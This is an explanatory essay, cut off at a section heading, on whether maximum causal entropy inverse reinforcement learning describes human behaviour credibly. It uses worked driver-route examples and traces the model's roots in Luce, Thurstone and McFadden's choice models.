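# Is maximum causal entropy a credible account of how people act?

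## Background: inferring what people want from what they do

Maximum causal entropy is a statistical principle for modelling a person's successive decisions as the results of earlier ones come in. It comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Its best-known use is in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function (a numerical description of what someone wants) that best explains observed behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of that task.

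The model assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and are otherwise as random as possible. Psychologists and economists had worked with similar assumptions for half a century before 2010. How well the model fits actual people matters because its errors can end up in the inferred reward.

### A driver's recorded routes

A driver's phone records every trip to work for a year. On most mornings the driver takes the motorway, on some the road along the river, and occasionally a detour through a housing estate for no apparent reason. Someone wants to work out from this record what the driver cares about, such as travel time, tolls, hills, scenery or the risk of a jam. A navigation service could use this information to suggest good routes in a city the driver has never visited.

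People have built systems that infer preferences from behavior. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues trained a model on over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers (*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, 2008). The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust used 110 million trips from Google Maps (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Researchers model the driver's problem as a Markov decision process. A *state* is the driver's situation at one moment, including the junction the car has reached and anything else that affects what happens next, such as the hour. An *action* is a move available in that state, such as a left turn. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, the slip road might lead to moving traffic on nine mornings in ten and to a jam on the other. The *reward* is a number for each state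 and action that measures how good or bad that step is for the driver, such as −1 for every minute and −3 for a toll. Researchers often define the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a step such as its minutes and tolls. They then have to infer the weights.

*Discounting* gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1 now. The *value* of an action is the total discounted reward expected from taking it and continuing from there. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish, here one drive from home to the office. The *demonstrations* are the recorded states and actions.

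Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much of a given reward as possible, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward, given demonstrations. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) relates it to revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring preferences from choices. A policy copied directly from a driver covers only the junctions in the record, but someone who knows how many minutes the driver would spend to avoid a toll can plan a route anywhere.

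### Why the inference needs a model of behaviour

Many different rewards fit the same record, even if the driver chooses perfectly. A reward of zero everywhere makes every route equally good, so it fits any record. Doubling every reward changes no choice. Streets the driver never had occasion to enter could have many different rewards without affecting the record. As Gleave and Toyer point out, some of this ambiguity is harmless, since a change of scale never alters which policy is best. The rest matters because two rewards that recommend the same choices at the recorded junctions can recommend different choices at others.

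Inferring what people want is even harder without the assumption that they choose perfectly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns: a reward and a *planner*, the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward into a policy. If the driver takes the motorway every morning, they might like fast roads and plan well, hate fast roads and plan so badly that they always choose the worst option, or care about nothing on the road and take the motorway out of routine. Each of these pairs of reward and planner produces the same behaviour, so watching the driver make the same choice for another year would not show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue with formal results that preferring simpler explanations does not identify the right pair either.

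We rule out the perverse driver because of a belief about how people choose, and that belief comes from outside the data. Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume some link between what people want and what they do, and if that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward may be wrong too.

The simplest assumption linking what people want to what they do is that they choose perfectly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the problem this way, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Real records soon violate this assumption. Suppose a driver cares only about time, and the motorway takes 20 minutes while the route through the housing estate takes 25. Over 100 mornings, the driver takes the motorway 99 times and, half asleep, the estate once. Under perfect choice and the true reward, the probability of taking the estate is zero.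 The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so it is also zero, even though the true reward correctly predicts the other 99 mornings.

That rules out the true reward because of one mistake. The only rewards left are those under which the two routes are equally good. For example, the driver might not care about time, or might like the estate just enough to make up for the extra five minutes.

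Working with averages instead of single choices does not help. The driver's average trip lasts 20.05 minutes, and a driver who minimises time perfectly averages 20. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues observe that usually no truly optimal policy reproduces the average features of the demonstrations, though many random ones do. To show the consequence, they took a controller that hovers a simulated helicopter optimally, added noise to its actions, recorded five runs of 100 steps, and gave the runs to two learning methods. Maximum margin planning looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations score better than the alternatives. It produced a controller that performed badly by the true cost function, because no cost function had an optimal trajectory with the features of the noisy runs. The controller from maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations. This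 is good evidence against assuming perfection but weak evidence about people, since the demonstrator was a program with random noise added, which is close to what the method presupposes.

### The softmax rule, temperature and entropy

The repair is to let people err, and to make costly errors rarer than cheap ones. Under the *softmax rule* a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by the *temperature*:

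P(option i) = exp(Vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ / T)

Here Vᵢ is the value of option i, the sum runs over all the options, and T is the temperature, which sets how random choices are for a given difference in value. Many papers use its inverse, beta. With two options, the odds depend only on the temperature and the difference between the two values. If the motorway is better than the river road by 1 and the temperature is 1, the odds are e to 1, about 2.7 to 1, so the driver takes the motorway 73% of the time. That share approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero and 50% as it rises.

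No option now has probability zero, so one sleepy morning no longer rules out the true reward. Gleave and Toyer give this as a reason for building randomness into the model, since any set of demonstrations then remains possible, even one that is not perfectly optimal for any non-trivial reward. A split of 99 to 1 corresponds to a value gap of about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99) at temperature 1, but also to a gap of about 9.2 at temperature 2, so the choices reveal the gap only relative to the temperature.

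*Shannon entropy* measures how unpredictable a random outcome is. To compute it, take the logarithm of each outcome's probability, flip the sign, and average over the outcomes, weighting each by its probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have, and a coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0. A driver who splits 73 to 27 comes out at 0.84 bits, not far from the fair coin. For a value gap of 1, entropy climbs with temperature like this:

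| Temperature | Better option | Worse option | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 52% | 48% | 1.00 |

*Causal entropy* extends the measure to a whole sequence. It is the total unpredictability of a person's actions, each conditioned only on what has been revealed by then, since the driver at the slip road does not yet know whether there is a jam beyond it. The maximum causal entropy model is the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrations' average features. Ziebart and colleagues proved in 2010 that this policy follows a softmax rule at every step. The argument for choosing it is that it is the most cautious policy that fits, because it assumes no more pattern than the averages require. That caution is sensible for a statistician with limited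 data, but whether drivers behave that way is an empirical question.

### Where the rule came from

The softmax rule is much older than inverse reinforcement learning. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. The axiom leads to the ratio rule, which Decision Science News describes in an account of Luce's career. Under the ratio rule, each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. The softmax rule is the ratio rule with strength set to the exponential of value divided by temperature.

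An older theory leads to the same formula. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that each option produces an inner impression that varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and that people pick the option with the strongest impression. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed that this theory yields exactly Luce's probabilities if the random part of each impression is independent and follows the double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve. Yellott (1977) then proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that once people choose among three options as well as two, no other distribution of independent, identical noise yields those probabilities. So anyone who uses the softmax rule and thinks of choice in Thurstone's way is assuming, perhaps unintentionally, a rather specific kind of noise.

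The economist Daniel McFadden turned Luce's formula into a practical tool. According to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, he began in 1965, when a graduate student at Berkeley asked for help with data on where the California highway department had chosen to put freeways. His conditional logit model, published in 1974, uses the same formula but interprets the probabilities differently. Luce treated the choice itself as random. In McFadden's model, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), each person always picks the best option, and the probabilities represent what the analyst cannot see.

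### Two standards of credibility

McFadden soon tested the model on a railway that had not yet opened. His team surveyed commuters while Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) was being built around San Francisco. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

The prediction was very accurate, but McFadden later wrote in ACCESS Magazine that the team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep using buses once the trains ran. These errors had little effect on the predicted total, though they would have mattered to a planner deciding whether stations needed car parks, since the model made access by car or bus look less important than it turned out to be.

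A model of behaviour can therefore be credible in two senses. It may predict what people do, so that given part of the driver's record, it assigns high probability to the turns in the rest. Or it may recover what the person values, accurately enough for someone to act on it in new circumstances, such as another city or a different toll. Imitating people well does not guarantee recovering their values. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

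An example in Rawat and Rust shows that a reward can fit a driver's past choices perfectly and still fail to predict what the driver will do when the roads change. The reward for each turn at each junction is the logarithm of how often the driver takes it. At temperature 1, the exponential in the softmax rule cancels the logarithm, so the model reproduces the driver's frequencies exactly, even when the choices form a sequence. If the city then closes a bridge on the driver's usual route, the model predicts that the driver will keep turning towards the bridge as often as before, because the reward contains only the old frequencies and nothing about minutes or dead ends. Testing the model on more mornings from before the closure would not reveal this fault, because it fits those mornings perfectly.

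## How the model turns rewards into action probabilities

The reward in Rawat and Rust's example reproduces every past choice because it has a separate number for each turn at each junction. The maximum causal entropy model usually has far fewer numbers to adjust. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues give it one weight per feature, and those weights determine the probability of every action, even at junctions missing from the record. The calculation works backwards from the end of the trip, and its steps contain most of the model's assumptions about people.

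### Causal entropy

For a trip with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, causal entropy is

H = Σₜ E[−log P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

where E is the average over the trips that the policy produces. Each term conditions an action only on what came before it. That is all that "causal" means here, and recent work such as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses the word in this way.

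Causal entropy is easily confused with two other quantities. Suppose the driver takes the motorway on 73% of mornings and the river road on the rest, and the motorway has a jam one time in ten. The causal entropy of the choice is 0.84 bits. The entropy of the choice given the whole sequence of states is 0, because anyone who knows where the car was a minute later also knows which way it turned. The entropy of the whole trip, states included, is 1.18 bits, because it also includes the uncertainty about the jam. A model that maximised the entropy of the whole trip would give the motorway extra probability because its traffic is less predictable, even though the driver has no control over the jam. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend causal entropy whenever actions have random outcomes.

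### Matching the averages

The model is the solution to an optimisation problem. Take the transition probabilities as given, and find the policy with the highest causal entropy that satisfies

E[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)] under the policy = average of Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ) in the demonstrations

where f(s, a) is the list of features of a step. If the driver's recorded trips average 20.05 minutes and 0.27 tolls, the model's trips must do so too.

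Abbeel and Ng gave the reason for matching averages. If the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of minutes and tolls, any policy with the same average minutes and tolls as the driver's earns the same average reward, whatever the weights. This fails if the driver also cares about something missing from the features, such as scenery, because two policies can have the same average minutes and tolls while one follows a river and the other passes a refinery.

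Ziebart and colleagues also prove a guarantee about how badly the resulting policy can predict in the worst case.

### Working backwards with soft values

The standard way to solve a problem like this is to turn the constraint into a price. Give each feature a weight θ, and maximise

causal entropy + θ · (expected features − observed features)

For any fixed weights θ, the observed features contribute only a constant, so they don't affect which policy is best. The best policy therefore maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, where the reward of a step is r(s, a) = θ · f(s, a). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines the model directly as this maximisation and multiplies the entropy by a constant called the temperature.

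The last decision of the trip is the easiest one to solve. The task is to choose probabilities pₐ that add up to 1 and maximise

Σₐ pₐ rₐ − Σₐ pₐ log pₐ

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must leave the expression's value unchanged to first order. That requires rₐ − log pₐ to be the same for every action. So log pₐ equals rₐ minus a constant, and pₐ is proportional to exp(rₐ). This is the softmax rule at temperature 1. Putting these probabilities into the expression gives its maximum value, log Σₐ exp(rₐ), which is the soft value of the last state.

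One step earlier, each action brings its own reward and then leads to a state whose soft value is now known. The same argument applies again, and so on back to the start of the trip:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

At the last step, the sum over next states drops out. With discounting, V(s′) is multiplied by the discount factor. At a temperature T other than 1, the middle line becomes V(s) = T log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/T), and the exponent in the last line is also divided by T. As T falls to zero, V(s) approaches the value of the best action, and the recursion becomes ordinary optimal planning (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Researchers usually measure rewards in units of the temperature, so that T = 1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning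 and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls this standard in both inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice.

In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues use "softmax" for the log-sum-exp function in the middle line, which returns a single number, a softened version of the maximum. This can mislead readers because most later work uses the word for the choice probabilities. For two options worth 1 and 0, "softmax" in the paper's sense is 1.31, while the softmax rule gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

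The soft value of 1.31 is higher than the value of the better option because it adds the entropy of the choice to the average reward. Someone who follows the softmax rule here earns 0.73 on average, and the entropy is 0.58 (in natural logarithms, which the recursion uses). The entropy is a bonus for having a choice. With n equally good options the bonus is log n, so a junction with two equally good roads has a soft value 0.69 higher than a junction with one, and a junction with ten has a soft value 2.30 higher. Adding an option always raises the soft value, though a terrible option adds almost nothing.

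### Learning the weights

So far the weights have been fixed. They can be estimated by adjusting them repeatedly, because the slope of the fit with respect to each weight is the observed average of its feature minus its expected average under the model.

In an example where the toll is the only feature, the motorway and the river road take equally long, but the motorway charges a toll, which the driver pays on 27 mornings out of 100. The search starts with a toll weight of 0, at which the model predicts that the driver pays on half of all mornings. The observed rate minus the predicted rate is 0.27 − 0.50 = −0.23, so the weight should go down. At −0.5 the model predicts payment on 38% of mornings, which is still too many. At −1 it predicts 27%, which matches the observed rate, so the search stops.

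On a road network the steps are the same, but each takes more computation. A backward pass computes soft values and action probabilities for the current weights. A forward pass starts from the driver's home, computes how likely the driver is to reach each junction, and adds up the expected minutes and tolls. Then each weight moves in the direction of its difference, and both passes run again.

Gleave and Toyer show that this procedure is also maximum likelihood estimation, meaning that it finds the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. With discounting, later actions count for less in the likelihood. Maximum likelihood is useful in practice because it also works for rewards that are not weighted sums of features, such as the output of a neural network. The original justification from entropy and matched averages does not apply to those rewards, though Gleave and Toyer report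 that they still seem to work well.

The procedure can't find a finite toll weight for a driver who never paid the toll. The softmax rule gives every action some probability, so a weight of −10 fits that record better than −5, and −20 fits better still. Ziebart and colleagues suggest requiring the averages to match only within a small margin. This keeps the weights finite, but their size then depends partly on the margin.

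The weights entered this derivation as Lagrange multipliers, set to make the averages match, rather than as a description of what the driver wants. Only the recursion's resemblance to ordinary planning suggests treating them as a reward. Gleave and Toyer say that this resemblance makes the reading "(somewhat) justified". The 2010 paper recommends interpreting utilities in the model as potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions. If people do choose by maximising reward plus entropy, the weights are their rewards. Otherwise the weights still reproduce the averages, but they don't necessarily measure what anyone wants.

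### A fork with three routes

Suppose the driver comes to a fork. The left road goes straight to the office. The right road leads to a second junction, where two roads go on to the office. All three routes are equally good, so let the reward of each be 0, and let the temperature be 1.

At the second junction, both options are worth 0, so the soft value is log(1 + 1) = 0.69. At the fork, turning left is worth 0 and turning right is worth 0.69. The exponentials are 1 and 2, so the driver turns right with probability 2/3. Each of the three routes has probability 1/3.

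The Boltzmann-rational model instead applies the softmax rule to the values of optimal play. A perfect planner at the second junction can get at most 0 from there. Both turns at the fork are therefore worth 0, so the driver turns right with probability 1/2. The left route has probability 1/2, and each route on the right has probability 1/4.

Both models describe a driver who chooses at random between equally good roads, but they differ in what the driver expects at the second junction. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the driver makes mistakes now but plans as though there will be none later. In the maximum causal entropy model, the driver expects to choose by the softmax rule at the second junction too, and the entropy of that later choice adds to the value of going there.

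When the outcome of each action is certain, the recursion gives each complete route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Three routes with equal total rewards therefore have probability 1/3 each, and the right turn has probability 2/3 because it leads to two of them. The temperature doesn't affect this result as long as the total rewards are exactly equal.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a fork like this one to argue against the Boltzmann-rational model, partly because the best route in that model may not be the most probable. If both routes on the right improve to 0.3, the Boltzmann-rational driver turns right 57% of the time and then splits evenly, so each of the better routes gets 29% while the worse route on the left gets 43%. The maximum causal entropy model gives 36% to each of the better routes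 and 27% to the worse one. The paper also notes that the Boltzmann-rational probabilities can change when the driver makes the same trip in reverse, because the branches then come in a different order.

The maximum causal entropy model avoids these problems, but its predictions depend on how many routes the analyst counts. If there are ten routes behind the right turn and one behind the left, all equally good, the predicted chance of turning right is 91%. If the right turn leads to one road with two lanes, and the analyst counts each lane as a route, the predicted chance is 2/3, the same as for two separate roads. Only data on real travellers can settle whether extra routes attract people in this way, particularly when the routes are nearly the same.

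The inferred reward also depends on the choice of model. Suppose a driver has three routes to work, two that start with a right turn and one that starts with a left. If the driver turns right on two mornings out of three, the three routes are equally good under the maximum causal entropy model, but the routes on the right are better by 0.69 under the Boltzmann-rational model. If the driver turns right on half of all mornings, the three routes are equally good under the Boltzmann-rational model, but both routes on the right are worse by 0.69 under the maximum causal entropy model. More data would not reduce this gap, because the two models give different rewards for the same frequencies.

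In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on the records of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403. The most likely route under maximum entropy shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the Boltzmann-rational model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Maximum entropy had a clearer advantage in the average log probability of a trip, which was −6.85, against −7.91 for the Boltzmann-rational model. It therefore predicted these drivers somewhat better, at least among the limited set of reasonably good routes that the researchers allowed. The test did not measure whether its weights were closer to what the drivers cared about.

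The Boltzmann-rational model can also be harder to fit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that its likelihood can have several peaks, so a search that keeps going uphill can get stuck on a low one. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the maximum causal entropy likelihood has a single peak, so the same search will find the best fit. This is a good reason for an engineer to prefer maximum causal entropy, but it is not evidence about how people choose.

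### A sure reward and a gamble

On a road network where every turn has a certain outcome, the 2008 and 2010 models are the same. They differ when outcomes depend on chance, such as when one option gives a sure reward of 1 and the other gives an even chance of 2 or 0.

In the maximum causal entropy model, the value of the gamble is its average, ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. The two options are worth the same, so the person takes the gamble with probability 1/2. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the same answer, since it also averages over chance.

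The 2008 model weights each whole trajectory by the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probability of the chance events along it. The sure option has a weight of e¹ = 2.72. Winning the gamble has a weight of ½e² = 3.69, and losing it ½e⁰ = 0.50. The gamble's total weight is therefore 4.19, so the person takes it with probability 4.19 / (4.19 + 2.72), or about 0.61.

This calculation favors the gamble because it takes the exponential of the rewards before averaging. The exponential grows faster and faster, so a good outcome adds more weight than an equally bad one removes. The gamble therefore counts as much as a sure reward of 1.43 (the logarithm of 4.19). The effect is much larger for long shots. A 10% chance of 10 is also worth 1 on average, but under the 2008 formula the person chooses it over the sure reward 99.9% of the time. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the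 probability of choosing it is still 1/2.

The weights also imply that a person who takes the even gamble wins it 88% of the time, since 3.69 is 88% of 4.19, when the true chance is 50%. Ziebart and colleagues describe this mistake in their 2010 paper as letting the person "pay" a penalty to ignore chance. Here the penalty is the logarithm of ½, or −0.69, and accepting it effectively lets the person choose the winning side. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, finds the same optimism in a related approach, which assumes that the person will turn out to have acted well and then infers which actions probably led there. He corrects this by holding the transition probabilities fixed while inferring the actions, which gives the same soft values as the 2010 model.

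The 2008 paper derived its formula by treating every chance event as if its outcome were already fixed. In each such world, each action has a definite result, and the simpler model applies. A person therefore chooses as if they knew how the coin would land, taking the gamble 73% of the time when it will win and 27% of the time when it will lose. In this symmetrical example, those figures average to 1/2. Averaging over all possible worlds is too much work in most problems, so the paper assumes that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour and uses the approximation that gives 0.61. The approximation was reasonable for taxi routes, which the paper modelled without any chance events. In general, though, it lets later events affect earlier choices. Conditioning each action only on the past prevents this.

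| Model | Turns right at the fork | Takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy (2010) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Whole trajectories (2008) | 2/3 | 0.61 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Because the 2008 formula mishandles chance, it can infer the wrong rewards. If a person takes the even gamble half the time, the formula fits this only if the sure option is worth 1.43 instead of 1, so someone indifferent to risk seems to place extra value on certainty. Gleave and Toyer give a more serious case, in which a safe path leads to a reward of 1 and a shortcut leads half the time to the same reward and half the time to −100. If the person discounts the future enough, the whole-trajectory model predicts that they will take the shortcut.

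In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the two treatments of chance on a simulated pursuit game in which three players move around a small grid and their moves sometimes fail. Maximum causal entropy predicted the players' actions better across six versions of the game. This result supports the way the model handles chance, but because the players were programs that computed optimal moves over varying time horizons, it is not evidence that people are indifferent to risk.

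### What the model assumes about people

Anyone who uses the model in its usual form assumes six things about behaviour:

1. Noise depends only on differences in value. Two roads whose values differ by 1 are equally easy to confuse whether they are familiar or new, and whether both are cheap or both are very costly.
2. One temperature applies everywhere, at the first junction and the last, early in the morning and late at night.
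3. The noise at each step is independent. A mistake at one junction does not make a mistake at the next one more likely.
4. The default is uniform. When the soft values of the available actions are equal, the person chooses each of them equally often.
5. The person knows the rewards and the transition probabilities from the first recorded step, and has nothing left to learn.
6. The person plans to the end of the task and takes their own future randomness into account.

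Some of these come from the principle and would be hard to drop without changing it. Others are conveniences that a researcher can drop by describing the problem in more detail.

The reliance on value differences and the single temperature come from the principle. Causal entropy counts the unpredictability of every step in the same way, whatever the state or action, so the formula cannot represent a junction that is especially confusing. A researcher can get around this with extra features, but the reward can then misrepresent what the person cares about. Suppose a driver cares about time as much at night as during the day, but is tired at night and chooses more erratically, as if the temperature had doubled. A model with a separate weight for minutes at night will fit this driver perfectly by halving that weight. Its predictions will be right, but its reward will wrongly imply that the driver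 cares half as much about time at night.

Another option is to let the temperature vary. Transport researchers use the same recursion as the 2010 paper under the name recursive logit, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) describes nested versions in which each state or road can have its own scale of noise. This changes the model of behaviour but not the reward. The modeller then has to decide which differences between night and day to attribute to noise and which to reward, because the choices at any one junction reveal only the ratio of reward to noise.

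The uniform default also comes from the principle, since entropy is highest when all options are equally likely. Levine shows that the assumption loses no mathematical generality, because any other default can go into the reward, but this makes the reward harder to interpret. A driver might see no difference between two roads but take the motorway nine times out of ten from habit. A model with a uniform default reproduces this exactly by making the motorway's reward higher by log 9, or about 2.2, so the habit looks like a strong preference.

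The assumption of independent noise comes mostly from how the model is usually implemented. In its general form, the 2010 model lets each action depend on the entire history of states and actions. To keep the explanation simple, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that features belong to single steps and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Most later users kept both assumptions. Under them, the state has to contain everything that matters for the next choice, and Tran and colleagues warn that a position on a map leaves out memory and habitual plans. Ziebart and colleagues gave the example of someone who brushes their teeth for 90 seconds, give or take 15. A model that treats stopping as a fresh choice at every moment tends to predict that very short sessions are the most common. Adding the time spent so far to the state would fix this, but there would be many more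 states to compute.

The principle takes the transition probabilities as given, and the usual implementation assumes that the person has the same ones in mind. The person does not have to see everything. One application in the 2010 paper is a simulated mechanic who has to find out why a car will not start. The mechanic cannot see which part is broken, so the model makes each action depend on all the tests and repairs so far. The mechanic still has to know how often each part fails. For someone who is learning those frequencies on the job, the state would also have to include their changing beliefs, and for someone who is finding out what they like, it would have to include their beliefs about the rewards. Few implementations include such beliefs in the state.

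A researcher can adjust how far ahead people look in the model by shortening the horizon or discounting the future more heavily. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the model becomes McFadden's logit for a single choice. But the principle fixes how people treat their own later randomness within that horizon. Skalse and Abate give an argument that this is realistic. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A perfect planner might choose the faster route, but someone who knows they sometimes make mistakes might prefer the direct train. Skalse and Abate suggest that the entropy term roughly captures this reasoning.

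The model makes a driver only partly cautious about their own future mistakes, as a small example shows. Suppose the left road at a fork gives a certain reward of 0, and the right road leads to a junction between a road worth 0 and a dead end worth −2. At temperature 1, a driver who reaches the junction enters the dead end 12% of the time, which lowers the expected reward by 0.24. A driver who foresaw these mistakes and cared only about reward would value the right road at −0.24 and take it 44% of the time. The maximum causal entropy model subtracts the same 0.24 but adds 0.37 for the entropy of the later choice, so it values the right road at +0.13 and the driver takes it 53% of the time. The model does favour a junction with two good roads over one with a good road and a dead end. But it also slightly favours the junction with the dead end over having no choice, whereas a driver who feared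 their own mistakes would do the opposite.

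## What the randomness in the model is taken to mean

Preferring a junction with a dead end to having no choice seems irrational only if entering the dead end is a mistake. The equations give the probability of each turn, but they do not show whether entering the dead end is a mistake, because several explanations of why a driver does not always turn the same way lead to the same probabilities.

Suppose a driver takes the motorway half the time and the river road half the time, on mornings that look identical in the record. The driver may have reasons that the record leaves out, in which case the even split reflects only what the observer does not know. Or the driver may find it too much effort to check which road is better, or may like to vary the route. Each explanation supports a different conclusion about what the driver wants, even though the record is the same.

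### The observer's caution

Ziebart and colleagues justified the model in 2010 with a theorem about forecasting. A forecaster gives a probability to each possible action. The forecaster's penalty, called *log loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the action that occurs. The penalty is 0.69 if that action was forecast at 50%, and 2.30 if it was forecast at 10%.

The theorem treats forecasting as a game. The forecaster announces a policy, and an imaginary opponent then picks the driver's true behaviour to make the average penalty as large as possible. The opponent can pick any behaviour consistent with the known transition probabilities and the average features of the demonstrations. The maximum causal entropy policy is the forecast with the smallest worst-case penalty.

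Suppose there are three routes to work, the motorway has a toll, and the driver pays it on 40% of mornings. If the toll is the only feature, the opponent has to put 40% on the motorway but can divide the other 60% between the river road and the housing estate in any way. The model forecasts 40% for the motorway and 30% for each of the other routes, and its average penalty is 1.09 however the opponent divides the 60%. A forecaster who guesses 40% for the motorway, 50% for the river road and 10% for the estate has an average penalty of only 0.78 if the driver never uses the estate, but 1.75 if the driver never uses the river road. In general, the model's average penalty is the same for every behaviour that matches the averages, so the opponent cannot raise it by choosing a different one.

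This game does not depend on how the driver decides. The theorem would still hold if the driver took the river road on even dates and the estate on odd ones. An even split between two roads in the forecast means only that the features give the forecaster no reason to expect one more than the other.

The guarantee is also limited as a claim about forecasting. It puts a ceiling on the penalty, but the forecast can still be inaccurate. It assumes that the forecaster knows the true averages, whereas a real record gives only estimates. It also applies only to the roads as they were. If the city closes a bridge, nobody yet knows the average features of the driver's new trips, so the guarantee doesn't apply. To predict those trips, the forecaster has to assume that the weights will stay the same, which is close to treating the weights as the driver's wants.

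The theorem therefore supports using the model to predict what the driver will do, but it has no bearing on whether the model's weights describe what the driver wants.

### Hidden payoffs

Economists derived the same equations by assuming that the driver never makes a mistake. According to Rawat and Rust, Rust extended McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices in 1987, an approach now called *dynamic discrete choice*. In both models, the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them.

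Each road has an extra reward or cost that the driver knows on reaching the junction but the observer never sees. For example, the driver might have a parcel to collect by the river, or might be tired and want to avoid the motorway. The driver adds this hidden payoff to the ordinary value of each road and takes the road with the highest total.

The hidden payoffs produce the softmax rule only if they follow the Gumbel distribution, which is the double exponential distribution in Holman and Marley's result, and are independent across roads and from one choice to the next. At temperature 1, the difference between two such payoffs is less than x with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). If the motorway is ordinarily better by 1, the driver takes it unless the river road's hidden payoff is higher by more than 1. The chance of taking the motorway is therefore 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, the same as under the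 softmax rule.

The soft values follow too. One step before a junction, the driver does not yet know the hidden payoffs there, and so values the junction at the average of the best total:

V(s) = E[maxₐ (Q(s, a) + εₐ)] = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Here εₐ is the hidden payoff of action a, which averages zero before the driver chooses. This is the same soft value as in the maximum causal entropy model, but the entropy bonus is now the average hidden payoff of the road the driver picks. With two roads worth 1 and 0, the driver takes the better road on 73% of mornings, with an average hidden payoff of 0.31, and the worse road on 27%, with an average of 1.31. The average over all mornings is 0.58, which equals the entropy of the choice.

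On this reading, it is sensible for the driver to like having a dead end available. The dead end is worse by 2, so the driver enters it only with a good reason, such as a friend who lives there, and can sensibly expect such reasons at later junctions too. A driver in the Boltzmann-rational model would act on hidden payoffs at the current junction but plan as if there would be none at later ones. Rawat and Rust regard the version with soft values as the internally consistent one.

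If the randomness stands for factors the driver knows and the observer doesn't, a driver who splits evenly between two roads is never indifferent, because exact ties have probability zero. At temperature 1, the chosen road is better than the other by 1.39 units of utility on average. An observer who mistook the even split for indifference and chose the road by coin flip would leave the driver worse off by an average of 0.69 units per trip.

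Economists rely on this reading when they calculate who gains from a policy. Rawat and Rust describe a model of car ownership in Denmark. Its estimated preferences imply that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most citizens better off. That conclusion depends on treating the estimates as people's actual preferences, because weights that only forecast behaviour could not show who would be better off.

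The assumptions about the hidden payoffs are the weak point. Rawat and Rust call both the Gumbel distribution and independence over time restrictive, and explain that researchers adopt them largely because they make the calculations manageable. Independence fails, for example, when a driver has to collect a child near the river five mornings in a row, because the hidden payoff is the same each morning.

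### Costly information

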